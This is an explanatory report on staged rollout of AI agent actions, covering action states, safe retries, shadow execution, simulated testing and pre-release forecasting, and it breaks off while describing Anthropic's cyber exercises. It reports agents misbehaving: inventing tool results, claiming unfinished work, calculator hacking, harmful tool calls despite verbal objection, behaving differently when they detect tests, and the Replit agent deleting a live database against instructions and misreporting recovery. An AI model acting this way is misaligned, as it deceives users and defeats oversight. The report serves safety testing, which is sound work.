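# Staged rollout of AI agent actions: simulation, shadow execution, live use and what counts as experience

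## What an agent action is and the stages before it takes effect

Staged rollout means giving an AI agent real power over a system in steps. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send emails, issue refunds or edit code as well as write text. Early in a rollout, the operator holds the agent's actions back, runs them against a stand-in for the real system, or has a person approve each one. The operator relaxes these restrictions as evidence about the agent's behaviour comes in. IMDA, Singapore's government agency for the digital sector, recommends gradual rollout in its framework for agentic AI because organisations cannot anticipate every risk before agents run in a live environment.

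This report uses an invented shop as its example throughout. The shop's support agent sees 2,000 customer tickets a week and proposes about 500 refunds averaging 40 dollars, or about 20,000 dollars in total. Most of those refunds are presumably right, but the shop doesn't know in advance which ones are wrong, and refunds are hard to get back once they reach a customer's card.

### How text becomes an action

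A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools with a description of each. The model can then write a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as the refund tool with an order number and an amount of 40 dollars. The call is still only text. A separate program, the executor, reads it, sends a matching request to the payment system and adds the reply to the conversation for the model to read before it writes anything further. In *Metis* (2026), a runtime design for software agents, these rounds repeat, with the results appended each time, until the model produces a turn without tool calls. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent similarly, as a system in which a language model makes the central decisions and the results of earlier actions inform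 later ones.

An action is a call by the agent to a tool or system outside the model. A side effect is a change that the action leaves in the world outside the agent's working memory. Issuing a refund has a side effect because it moves money, while looking up an order has none worth worrying about. A call can also change more than its wording suggests. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid in a database. The update sets off a trigger (a rule inside the database that runs automatically), which inserts a notification that nobody approved, and the call still returns "success".

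Agent actions can be staged because the model only proposes a call and a separate executor carries it out, so an operator can stop the call in between. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the code-hosting company's product for running agents on code repositories, uses this separation and entered public preview in June (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) gives the agent read-only permissions and has a gateway record the operations it requests in a file. A separate job, which alone holds the write credentials, reads the file and checks the operations' structure, number and target before changing anything. If someone hides an instruction in a bug report and the model follows it, an attack known as prompt injection, the attacker gains read access plus any operations that pass those checks. GitHub concedes that an agent can still produce plausible but inappropriate content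 within its limits.

### The states of one action

Designers of agent runtimes have not agreed on one list of states. The list below combines several designs from 2026 and gives the states plain names. Few actions pass through every state.

| State | What has happened | Change in the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has asked for the action; nothing has carried it out | None |
| Checked | Software has tested the request against fixed rules | None |
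| Previewed | A preview (dry run) has reported what the action would change | None |
| Approved | A person or a policy has agreed to this particular action | None |
| Executed | The executor has sent the action to the real system | Likely |
| Confirmed | A check in the real system has found the effect | Yes |
| Reversed | A later action has undone the effect | Undone, perhaps not fully |
| Rejected | A rule or a person has refused the action | None |
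| Expired | The approval or the waiting time ran out before execution | None |
| Failed | The real system has established that the action did not go through | None that lasts |
| Outcome unknown | The executor sent the action and got no usable reply | Nobody can tell yet |

A rejected action differs from one that is waiting. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and their tools, puts actions that need approval in a "deferred" state and evaluates them again when the approval decision arrives. If the layer cannot produce a valid decision record, it denies the action. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) holds an action when required facts are missing and rejects it when reliable facts confirm a violation. In the shop, a refund is held if the delivery record hasn't loaded and rejected if the order has already been refunded. A queue that doesn't separate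 held refunds from rejected ones will drop some that should go through or keep retrying some that shouldn't.

An approval can become outdated before the action takes effect. In the invoice case, the company might blocklist the vendor after somebody has approved the payment, and a system that only checks whether an approval exists would still accept the old one. EffectMatch, the runtime that Zhang and colleagues built, ties each approval to the current state of the task and lets the executor use it once.

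The step from executed to confirmed is easy to skip, because a reply of "success" looks like the end of the matter. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) puts a separate verifying state between executing and completed, in which the system assesses the result and its side effects. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) keeps approval and execution as separate records under one request identifier, so that an approved action that then broke down doesn't pass for a completed one. EffectMatch is stricter than either. It compares the set of changes that the application approved, A, with the set that the action actually made, E:

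- The outcome is exact if the runtime has established every change within its field of view and E = A.
- It is diverged if the runtime has established every change and E differs from A, as with the stray notification.
- It is indeterminate if the runtime cannot show that it saw every change.

On twelve business tasks, EffectMatch let all clean executions through and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault, but the researchers chose those faults themselves. The neatest part of the method also needs a database that holds changes open for inspection before making them permanent. A payment request to another company's server usually can't be held this way, so the runtime can only keep the doubtful result visible and stop the work that depends on it.

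An unknown outcome typically starts with a timeout. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes two runs that time out identically, although in one the supplier did nothing and in the other it performed the request but the reply was lost. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) add a third case, in which the original request is still running and will take effect later. Looking up the refund may not show which case applies, because the record can lag behind the event. A weak "not found" fits all three cases, and an unprotected retry pays the refund twice in the last two. Liu, Liu and Lu count a retry as justified if there is authoritative proof that the original attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later, or if the retry carries the original idempotency key. The key is an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and avoid performing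 it again.

The same study gives some reason not to let the model make that choice. When the prompt also displayed an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key in 40 of 40 decisions under every wording. The study used four synthetic tasks and wordings that the researchers picked, so the rates won't carry over to a real shop. But an executor that always resends the original key avoids this particular error whichever model is used. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) handles the problem at the executor level by having the client record the outcome as unknown, then retry or query under the same identifier to resolve it.

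### One refund from start to finish

Suppose a shop takes payments through Stripe, and a customer writes that a 40-dollar lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the order and proposes a 40-dollar refund. The executor checks that the order exists, that the customer paid at least 40 dollars for it and that the shop hasn't already refunded it.

The preview lists what would change. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the money would go from the shop's Stripe balance back to the original payment method, and Stripe would keep its fee on the original payment. Stripe would also email the customer if the shop has turned that on and stored an address. The email is a side effect that isn't stated in the instruction "refund 40 dollars", and it can't be undone once sent.

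A staff member then approves a single refund of this amount for this order. If the customer disputes the charge with the bank while the refund is queued, the approval should expire. Stripe recommends accepting or challenging a dispute instead of issuing a refund, to avoid reimbursing the customer twice.

The executor sends the request with an idempotency key, and the refund is now an executed action. Stripe's *The Refund object* gives it one of five statuses: pending, requires_action, succeeded, failed or canceled. For refunds that need the customer's bank details, "succeeded" means that Stripe expects the money to arrive. Customers generally see a credit about 5 to 10 business days after the request, and a failed refund can take up to 30 days to come back. A workable rule for the shop is to read the refund's status from Stripe, mark it confirmed on "succeeded" and reopen it if a failure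 notice follows. If all 500 weekly refunds went out, about 2,100 refunds, worth some 86,000 dollars, would be inside the 30-day window at any time and could still fail. Stripe describes such failures as rare.

Reversal is possible only briefly. Stripe lets the shop cancel some card refunds for a short period, by hand in its web console, and after that the shop would have to ask the customer for the money. (Stripe's own term "reversal" means something else, a refund issued so early that the original charge simply disappears from the customer's statement.)

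The lamp refund could have ended differently. If a check had found an earlier refund, this one would have been rejected. If the payment method could not receive refunds directly, Stripe would have emailed the customer for bank details and marked the refund failed if the customer didn't reply by the deadline. If the connection had dropped just after the executor sent the request, the outcome would have stayed unknown until the executor repeated the request with the same key or found proof of what happened.

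### Two things called staged rollout

The stages above apply to a single refund. A new version of the agent (a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and rules) also goes through stages, over weeks or months, and people call both processes "staged rollout". The version's stage determines which stages a refund can reach.

| Stage of the version | What happens to a proposed refund | Who refunds the real customer |
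|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | It becomes a simulated action, carried out only against a stand-in for the payment system | There is no real customer |
| Shadow execution | The executor records it and does not send it | Staff, as before |
| Approval of each action | The executor sends it once a person agrees | The executor, with consent from staff |
| Limited live use | The executor sends it without asking, below a cap or on a share of tickets | The executor within the limit, staff beyond it |
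| Full use | The executor sends it without asking, under standing rules | The executor |

Promotion is the decision to move an agent, or one type of action, to a stage with more real effect. The value of a pass in the simulated environment depends on fidelity, which is how closely the simulator's replies match those the real system would have given.

Published sequences for rolling out a version of a system agree on the broad order. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, starts with replaying known failures, followed by simulation, sandboxed tool use, deliberate attacks, shadow mode, a small live release with fast rollback, and monitoring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers learned controllers for networks and other safety-critical systems, has a similar sequence. Neither includes a separate stage in which a person approves each action. That seems a mistake for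 refunds, because approval is the only stage in which the agent's proposals can lead to real payments and a person can still stop every one.

A customer-support system deployed at T-Tech does have such a stage, as described in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026). The team first logged how human operators worked, then had a model propose actions that operators accepted or corrected. In a calibration phase, the system executed actions that a second model rated as safe enough, while a person reviewed the last step of each session. Sessions ran from end to end without a person only after that phase, and 45% of them eventually did. Even in the phase with human approval, steps that didn't affect the customer or the company could run automatically, while messages to customers waited for an operator.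 One version can therefore be at two stages at once, depending on the action. For example, the shop could let its agent tag tickets freely long before letting it issue refunds.

Gradual release can also serve purposes other than checking safety. Ge and colleagues recount how Anthropic updated its research agent by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually shifting traffic to the new one, to avoid breaking tasks in progress. A shop that sends 5% of its tickets to a new version limits the number of bad refunds that version can make, but doesn't check any refunds by doing so.

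### GitHub's ladder

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes a sequence for workflows that change code repositories. The sequence begins with report-only mode, followed by staged mode, and then shadow evaluation if the team needs to test real writes safely. Direct writes to the production repository come last.

In staged mode, the agent does its full analysis, but the system shows a preview of each write instead of performing it. GitHub's *Staged Mode* lists what the preview contains for each type of output. For a proposed code change, it contains the title, description, branch and line-by-line differences. A team can stage one type of output and let the others run normally. In shadow evaluation, the writes are real but go to a safe target outside production, such as a temporary repository.

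The two modes catch different faults. Previews suit a team that doubts the agent's judgement. They can't reveal colliding runs, duplicate comments or missing permissions, because no write takes place, so GitHub recommends shadow evaluation for those faults. For refunds, a preview would be a daily list of the payments the agent proposed, and shadow evaluation would use a payment test account where the agent issues refunds without moving real money. A week without errors on the test account would show that the shop's software works, but it would show almost nothing about whether the customers deserved their refunds.

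### What "shadow" means

GitHub's shadow evaluation makes real changes to a copy. In Freshdesk, a customer service product, "shadow" means something different. *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode* describes an agent that works on live tickets and adds its draft reply as a private note. Staff can insert the draft into the editor, change it and send it, or ignore it. Nothing goes to a customer automatically. The mode still has side effects, because each note is a write to a real ticket and can trigger the business's automation rules. Staff who have read the draft also can no longer check it independently.

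In the remaining use, nobody handling the case sees the run's output. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the new controller logs what it would have done while the existing one keeps control. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* applies the idea to agents, which receive real inputs but have all their side effects blocked. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), written for smaller companies, gives a looser description that would also fit Freshdesk's drafts. Its agent works beside the existing process and causes no external effects autonomously.

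From here on, shadow execution means running an agent on live inputs but blocking its writes, while others do the real work without first seeing its proposals. Freshdesk's arrangement is closer to human approval, and GitHub's is a test against a stand-in.

When the shop's agent calls for a refund in shadow execution, the executor does not carry out the call. This is a suppressed write. The call still needs a reply, so the executor may return a stand-in, such as "refund succeeded", which can't be checked against a real outcome because no refund took place. In the agent's transcript, that reply can look exactly like one from a refund that a customer received. Each record therefore needs its provenance, meaning who or what produced it, when and at which stage. Experience here means a record of situation, action and result that people use to judge or train an agent, and it is much less useful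 if the executor made up the result.

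## Testing the agent in a simulated environment

In a simulated environment, an agent works through tickets while a stand-in for the real system answers its tool calls, so a wrong refund loses no money. The shop can run the same ticket a hundred times, or try a fraudulent one, without involving a customer. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), gives high costs, safety risks and privacy concerns as the usual reasons for not letting agents practise in the real world. It also finds that researchers have established ways to check whether a simulated environment works correctly, but have done much less to study how closely it matches the real system.

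The shop can write the stand-in as code, have a language model make up the replies, or replay old tickets with the new agent.

### A coded sandbox

For a coded sandbox, an engineer writes a small copy of the payment system, consisting of a database of orders, payments and refunds and the functions that change it. A script restores the database to the same starting point before each run. The same call then always gives the same result, so the shop can compare two versions of the agent on identical tickets. The shop can also inspect the final database, for example to see whether refunds on any order exceed what the customer paid.

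Checking the database is a more reliable way to find out what an agent did than reading its closing message. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models clearly unethical workplace requests and tools to carry them out. In 8.57% of the cases with a substantive tool call, the model refused or objected in words but made a harmful call anyway. The researchers sent the models simulated replies during the conversation, then ran the recorded calls in a sandbox to see what changed. This takes fewer resources than connecting the sandbox to the conversation, but the model may get a reply that the sandbox would not have given.

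The main drawback of a coded sandbox is the labour needed to build it. Hand-built test suites stay narrow. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) count five domains in one well-known suite and eight in another. A sandbox also lacks whatever its engineer didn't think of. The first version of a refund sandbox would probably return "succeeded" at once and leave out the refund that stays pending for a week, or the failure notice that arrives three weeks later.

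Recorded traffic can reveal some of these omissions. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares coded copies of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace software suite, with 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. For each interaction, the researchers reconstructed the state of the real system just before the call and loaded it into the copy, so that any difference in the reply came from the copy's logic. The copies scored about three times as high as a simpler baseline on two measures of text similarity, mostly because the baseline returned generic errors where the real server gives specific codes. Because the baseline was weak, the copies could still differ greatly from the real tools. The method is still worth reusing, as is the choice to make half the sample failures, because a hastily written copy is likely to be least accurate in its error replies.

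### A language model that invents the replies

The second option is to have a language model write what each tool would have returned, based on the tool's description. This takes far less work per tool. Castellani and colleagues generated 73,883 usable tools across 6,800 environments this way. They tested the simulated replies with 161 calls to 20 tools that also existed as code, and 151 of the replies (94%) matched the code's. Most mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether a tool checks the login or the arguments first.

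Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) report a much less favorable result in *EnvSimBench*, which scored the simulated system's state as well as the reply. They gave seven models the system's current contents, a tool call and the tool's code. Each model had to write the reply and list every change the call would make, and the researchers then ran the code to get the right answers. The 400 cases came from 167 environments.

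The models got the resulting state right 97 to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36 to 72% for a single change and at most 4% for five. These errors often didn't show in the replies. In cases with three or more changes where the state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50 to 64% of the time.

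These figures probably understate how accurate a practical simulator would be. Liu and colleagues ran the models without extended reasoning and counted a state as wrong if any field differed, including timestamps that nobody could predict without running the code. However, they gave each model the correct starting state every time, while a simulator that has to keep track of the state from the conversation can also carry its own mistakes forward.

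A refund creates a refund record, lowers the shop's balance, raises the refunded total on the order and may queue an email. Suppose the simulating model replies "refund succeeded" but doesn't update the refunded total. The next lookup then shows the order as not refunded. If the agent refunds it again, it looks careless, although the simulator caused the mistake. The obvious fix is to keep balances and orders in code and have the language model write only the free text, such as customers' messages. Li and colleagues list such combinations of code and model among the promising directions for future work.

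Simulated tools can make an agent look more or less safe than it is. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites Ruan and colleagues (2024) for a false-positive rate of 31.2% in tests in which a model writes the tool replies, so some of the unsafe behaviour these tests flag isn't a real failure. But the same review finds that more realistic tests consistently report higher rates of unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that cover similar risks. A shop therefore can't correct a simulated failure rate by adding or subtracting a margin.

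These tests also need simulated customers, and language models are undemanding in that role. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real people with 31 simulated users on τ-bench, a test of tool-using agents. The simulated users created an "easy mode" that inflated the agents' success rates, so a refund agent tested only with polite, clear customers has not been tested thoroughly. The simulated users also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people said when they were dissatisfied.

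### Replaying past work with a new model

Replay tests the new agent on messages from real customers. The shop takes a ticket from last month, cuts the conversation off just before the reply, and has the new agent answer. The wording, the missing order number and the irritation are all genuine. However, the shop needs a stock of past conversations and permission to use them, and the replay can't continue once the new agent does something different from the old one. If the old agent asked for a photo and the new one offers a refund, nobody knows what that customer would have written next.

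OpenAI has published the most detailed test of this approach under the name Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps, which here become six because forecasting deserves its own:

1. Sample prefixes. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, which is the prefix, and deletes the rest.
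2. Regenerate the reply. The candidate model, X, answers each prefix in a setting that resembles the live product.
3. Audit. An automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze the graders. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions with which another model will detect each one.
5. Forecast. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast of how often that behaviour will occur after release.
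6. Check. After release, the team runs the same graders on X's live conversations and compares the rates.

The final comparison requires frozen graders because if the team changed a grader between the forecast and the check, a difference in rates could come from the grader instead of the model. The comparison can't reveal an error that the grader makes both times, so a matching forecast shows only that the *measured* rate was predictable.

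The study used about 1.3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and the rest mostly concern honesty and conduct, such as inventing tool results. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, file attachments, coding agents and traffic from companies that build on OpenAI's models. A shop's refund agent would have been in that last group.

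The team made its GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but did not complete them before the model's release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulator after the model came out, registered a revised set on 20 April and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. It then corrected two errors, both of which had favoured its method over the alternatives. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

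### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues compared the method with OpenAI's existing test, a collection of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, and with the assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 92% of cases (12 of 13), compared with 54% (7 of 13) for the difficult prompts. All 13 cases concern disallowed content and are pooled from three releases. Three of the five cases that separate the methods concern extremism, where the difficult prompts produced a failure rate of zero for every model and so predicted no direction. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with smaller changes, replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. Replay has an advantage here, but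 13 cases are too few to show that it is as large or as certain as the percentages suggest.

Replay did not significantly beat the assumption that nothing would change (p = 0.66). For GPT-5.4, it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, about what chance would produce. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 stable ones. OpenAI argues that the large changes matter most for a release decision, which seems right. But a team can't know before release which categories will have large changes, so it can't choose to trust the method only for those.

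Some individual forecasts, per 100,000 replies, show how uneven the results were:

| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work that isn't finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning marks as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
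| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result, in which replay correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. This result is also the most relevant to a refund agent, which might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when it hasn't.

The forecast in the last row was the least accurate. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In the shop's 2,000 weekly tickets, the behaviour would appear about every ten days at the actual rate, rather than once every seven months as forecast. Williams and colleagues concede that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

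Typical errors were much smaller. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a true rate of 10 would typically be estimated as 15 or 6.7. Estimates this accurate can distinguish common problems from rare ones but can't show that a new version is 20% safer than the old one.

Calculator hacking is also the evidence for the audit step. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later ran its audit on a simulated release of that model and found that the audit would have caught it. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in those releases, so the audit was tested on just one case, in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

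### Splitting the error between simulator and inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the simulator behaves differently from the live product or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated the two with one extra run. After GPT-5.4's release, they replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live traffic. That run has the right model and the right inputs, so any remaining difference from the live rate comes from the simulator. Comparing it with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's traffic, isolates the effect of the inputs. The two errors multiply:

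forecast ÷ live rate = (rate on old inputs ÷ rate on own inputs) × (rate on own inputs ÷ live rate)

The first bracket is the input error and the second is the simulator error. If the old inputs halve a rate and the simulator doubles it, the forecast is exactly right only because the two errors cancel, so it may fail at the next release.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulator, which is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulator but can't control what customers write. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the simulator generated replies through different software from the live product's, and has since fixed the mismatch.

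A shop can run the same check before it tests a new version of its agent. It replays last month's tickets with the version that handled them and compares the proposals from the replay with the original ones. If the old agent proposes 600 refunds in the replay but originally proposed 500, the shop needs to fix the stand-in before results for the new version mean much.

However, the reassuring figure for inputs comes only from these releases, in which one ChatGPT model replaced a similar one and users carried on much as before. A shop with no previous agent only has tickets that staff answered, and customers may write differently once they notice that a machine grants refunds. Public chats are a poor substitute for a shop's own tickets. When OpenAI used WildChat, a collection of volunteers' chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44 times. Sheahan and Carroll (2026),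 in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents than for the others.

### Failures too rare for replay

Replay can find a failure only if a conversation in its sample triggers it. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the probability that a replay of n conversations contains it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A replay of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its own experiments at a failure rate of about one in 200,000 messages.

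The shop has far less data. A year of tickets is about 104,000 conversations, so a failure must occur in at least about one in 35,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing once. A single appearance may not be enough, since somebody still has to notice it. When OpenAI's team searched for new misbehaviour, it assumed that its audit would reliably catch a new type only after ten occurrences.

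Replaying more old conversations doesn't help find failures that those conversations can't trigger. If the new agent can also change delivery addresses, last year's tickets contain no customer who has learned to exploit that. OpenAI therefore keeps adversarial testing alongside replay. Williams and colleagues also suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the rates afterwards, which they have not yet done. The shop would then replay every ticket involving a disputed charge or a repeat claimant, but only a sample of the routine tickets.

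### Replaying an agent that uses tools

The results so far concern single replies in chat. An agent's run can contain hundreds of tool calls, and each call depends on the state of files and services at that moment. It is often impossible to rebuild that state exactly, and letting an untested model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues tried a way around this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees of Codex, the company's coding agent. The runs came from GPT-5.4, and the team replayed them with GPT-5.5 while another copy of GPT-5.4 made up the tool replies. They gave this tool simulator four aids:

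- The original run. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a dropped connection.
- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container. Commands that need no network can run there for real.
- A searchable database of past tool calls and replies from other runs, which shows what a given tool's replies look like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would have returned.

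All four have counterparts in the shop: the old ticket's log, a snapshot of the order database, an archive of Stripe's replies and read-only lookups. The snapshot should take priority over the live lookup, because an order from last month may have been refunded since. Later incidents with test runs have shown that read-only access must also actually be enforced.

To measure realism, the team showed a second model, the discriminator, the start of a run followed by two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The discriminator chose the simulated ending as the real one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

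### Why passing as real does not settle the safety rates

A score near 50% means that this discriminator could not tell the endings apart. The discriminator and the tool simulator both used GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots. Over eight rounds, the team alternated between tuning the simulator's instructions to raise its score and tuning the discriminator's instructions to strengthen it. This made the test harder than a fixed discriminator would have, but the score still depends on how good the discriminator became.

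Even a perfect discriminator could miss the problem, because the realism score is an average over all runs and safety often depends on a few. Suppose that 1% of real refund runs contain a timeout, that the simulator never produces one, and that the discriminator always recognises a real run by its timeout and otherwise guesses. The simulated run then passes as real in half of the remaining 99% of pairs, or 49.5% overall, which is the same as OpenAI's score. If the agent pays twice after half of the timeouts, the shop's 500 weekly refunds include two or three double payments that never appear in the simulation.

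OpenAI's simulator is better than this invented one because it can copy failures from the original run. But as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, this helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. The new model is most likely to do something new in those runs, where the simulator has to generate responses without a record to copy. A discriminator would also miss the state errors that Liu and colleagues measured if the replies read well and the contradiction never became visible.

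Comparing rates of misbehaviour directly is better evidence. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's coding runs with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates agreed with the real ones "just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words. This suggests the simulator is accurate for a model that behaves like the one in the logs. For GPT-5.5, the replay predicted more misbehaviour in most categories, but the paper does not compare this prediction with GPT-5.5's later use inside the company, the kind of check that made the chat study convincing.

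### Evaluation awareness

A simulated test can also understate risk if the model can tell that it is being tested, because the model may then behave better than it would with customers. This ability or tendency to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness.

Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in two main ways. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls them unprompted and prompted. The unprompted measure is how often a model mentions being in a test in its reasoning or answers. For the prompted measure, researchers ask a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does this with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and words the question about each in several ways.

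Williams and colleagues used both kinds of measure on GPT-5.2 and added a third, "metagaming", which covers any reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader might want to see. They compared purpose-built tests, replays and live ChatGPT traffic:

| Measure | Purpose-built tests | Replays | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test when the model is asked | 98.9–100% | 5.12% | 5.38% |
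| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

The purpose-built tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some live users also set the model puzzles or homework, which accounts for much of the 5% in real traffic. Replays closely matched live traffic, but the comparison favoured replay because GPT-5.2 was answering prefixes from its own conversations, and in chat, where few tool replies could look wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, uses a similar comparison and finds that its model mentions being tested about as often in safety tests as in deployment, except in tests with manipulative prompts. There the model sometimes points out the manipulation, which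 may be desirable.

Simulated tools give a model more signs that its environment isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 security exercises with simulated tools, after one of the institute's earlier test runs had targeted real people. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. In a related experiment, Astra's awareness was so high that the researchers left its results out.

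This matters for how OpenAI now uses replay. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The four aids may make OpenAI's simulator harder to spot than the institute's, so the 89% doesn't apply to it directly. Still, without knowing how often Astra recognised the simulation, it is hard to know how much of the improvement would hold on real systems.

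Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish a model that thinks its environment is simulated from one that thinks its conduct is being tested. The first may act more recklessly than it would in reality because it expects no victims, while the second may act more carefully. Anthropic's newer models misbehaved less in these exercises than its earlier Mythos 5, but they also suspected a test of their conduct far more often, and the researchers could not say whether that suspicion explained the improvement. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the purpose in 45%.

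A model's claim that its situation isn't real is a weak excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such claims in 0.76% of its live internal traffic, where the systems were real. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. If the shop's agent refunds an order twice and writes in its log that this is only a test, the shop should still count the double refund as a failure.

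The shop can reduce the clues that reveal a simulation and measure what remains. The institute's case study distinguishes test awareness caused by the task from test awareness caused by the environment. A customer demanding 9,000 dollars for a lamp would look like a test in any software. An order number of 12345, an email address at example.com or a payment reply with a missing field is a defect in the simulated software. The shop could give a model 100 simulated and 100 real transcripts of similar tickets and ask it to sort them. If it succeeds, the shop can use its stated reasons as a list of things to fix, though some will be guesses.

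## Keeping simulated actions away from real systems

A lifelike simulation gives the agent few clues that it is in a test, or that one of its connections leads to a real system by mistake, so the simulation's builders have to make sure that none does. An action is simulated because the executor sends it to a stand-in. Requests go to the same place even if the prompt includes "this is a test" or the agent remarks that nothing around it is real.

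Whether a refund moves real money depends on the address to which the executor sends the request and the key that identifies the account. With the key to the shop's payment test account, a 40-dollar refund moves no money. If an engineer copies the live key onto the test machine, the same call sends a customer real money, and the agent's transcript may look identical.

### The Replit case

Replit is a service on which people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he said the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production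 at the time, so a command the agent ran during development reached the live data. The app was a demo, but the deleted data was real, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent only plans. The separation matters most, because Lemkin had already tried instructing the agent and it hadn't worked.

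Replit now uses the same variable name, `DATABASE_URL`, for both databases. In the agent's sessions it points to the development database, and in the published app it normally points to the production one. According to Replit's documentation, the label `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` in the workspace doesn't mean that the workspace uses the production database. One has to check the database connection to find out which data the agent can delete.

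### Anthropic's exercises with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a more serious failure of separation. Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can break into computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret from a machine on a practice network. According to the prompts, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had noticed.

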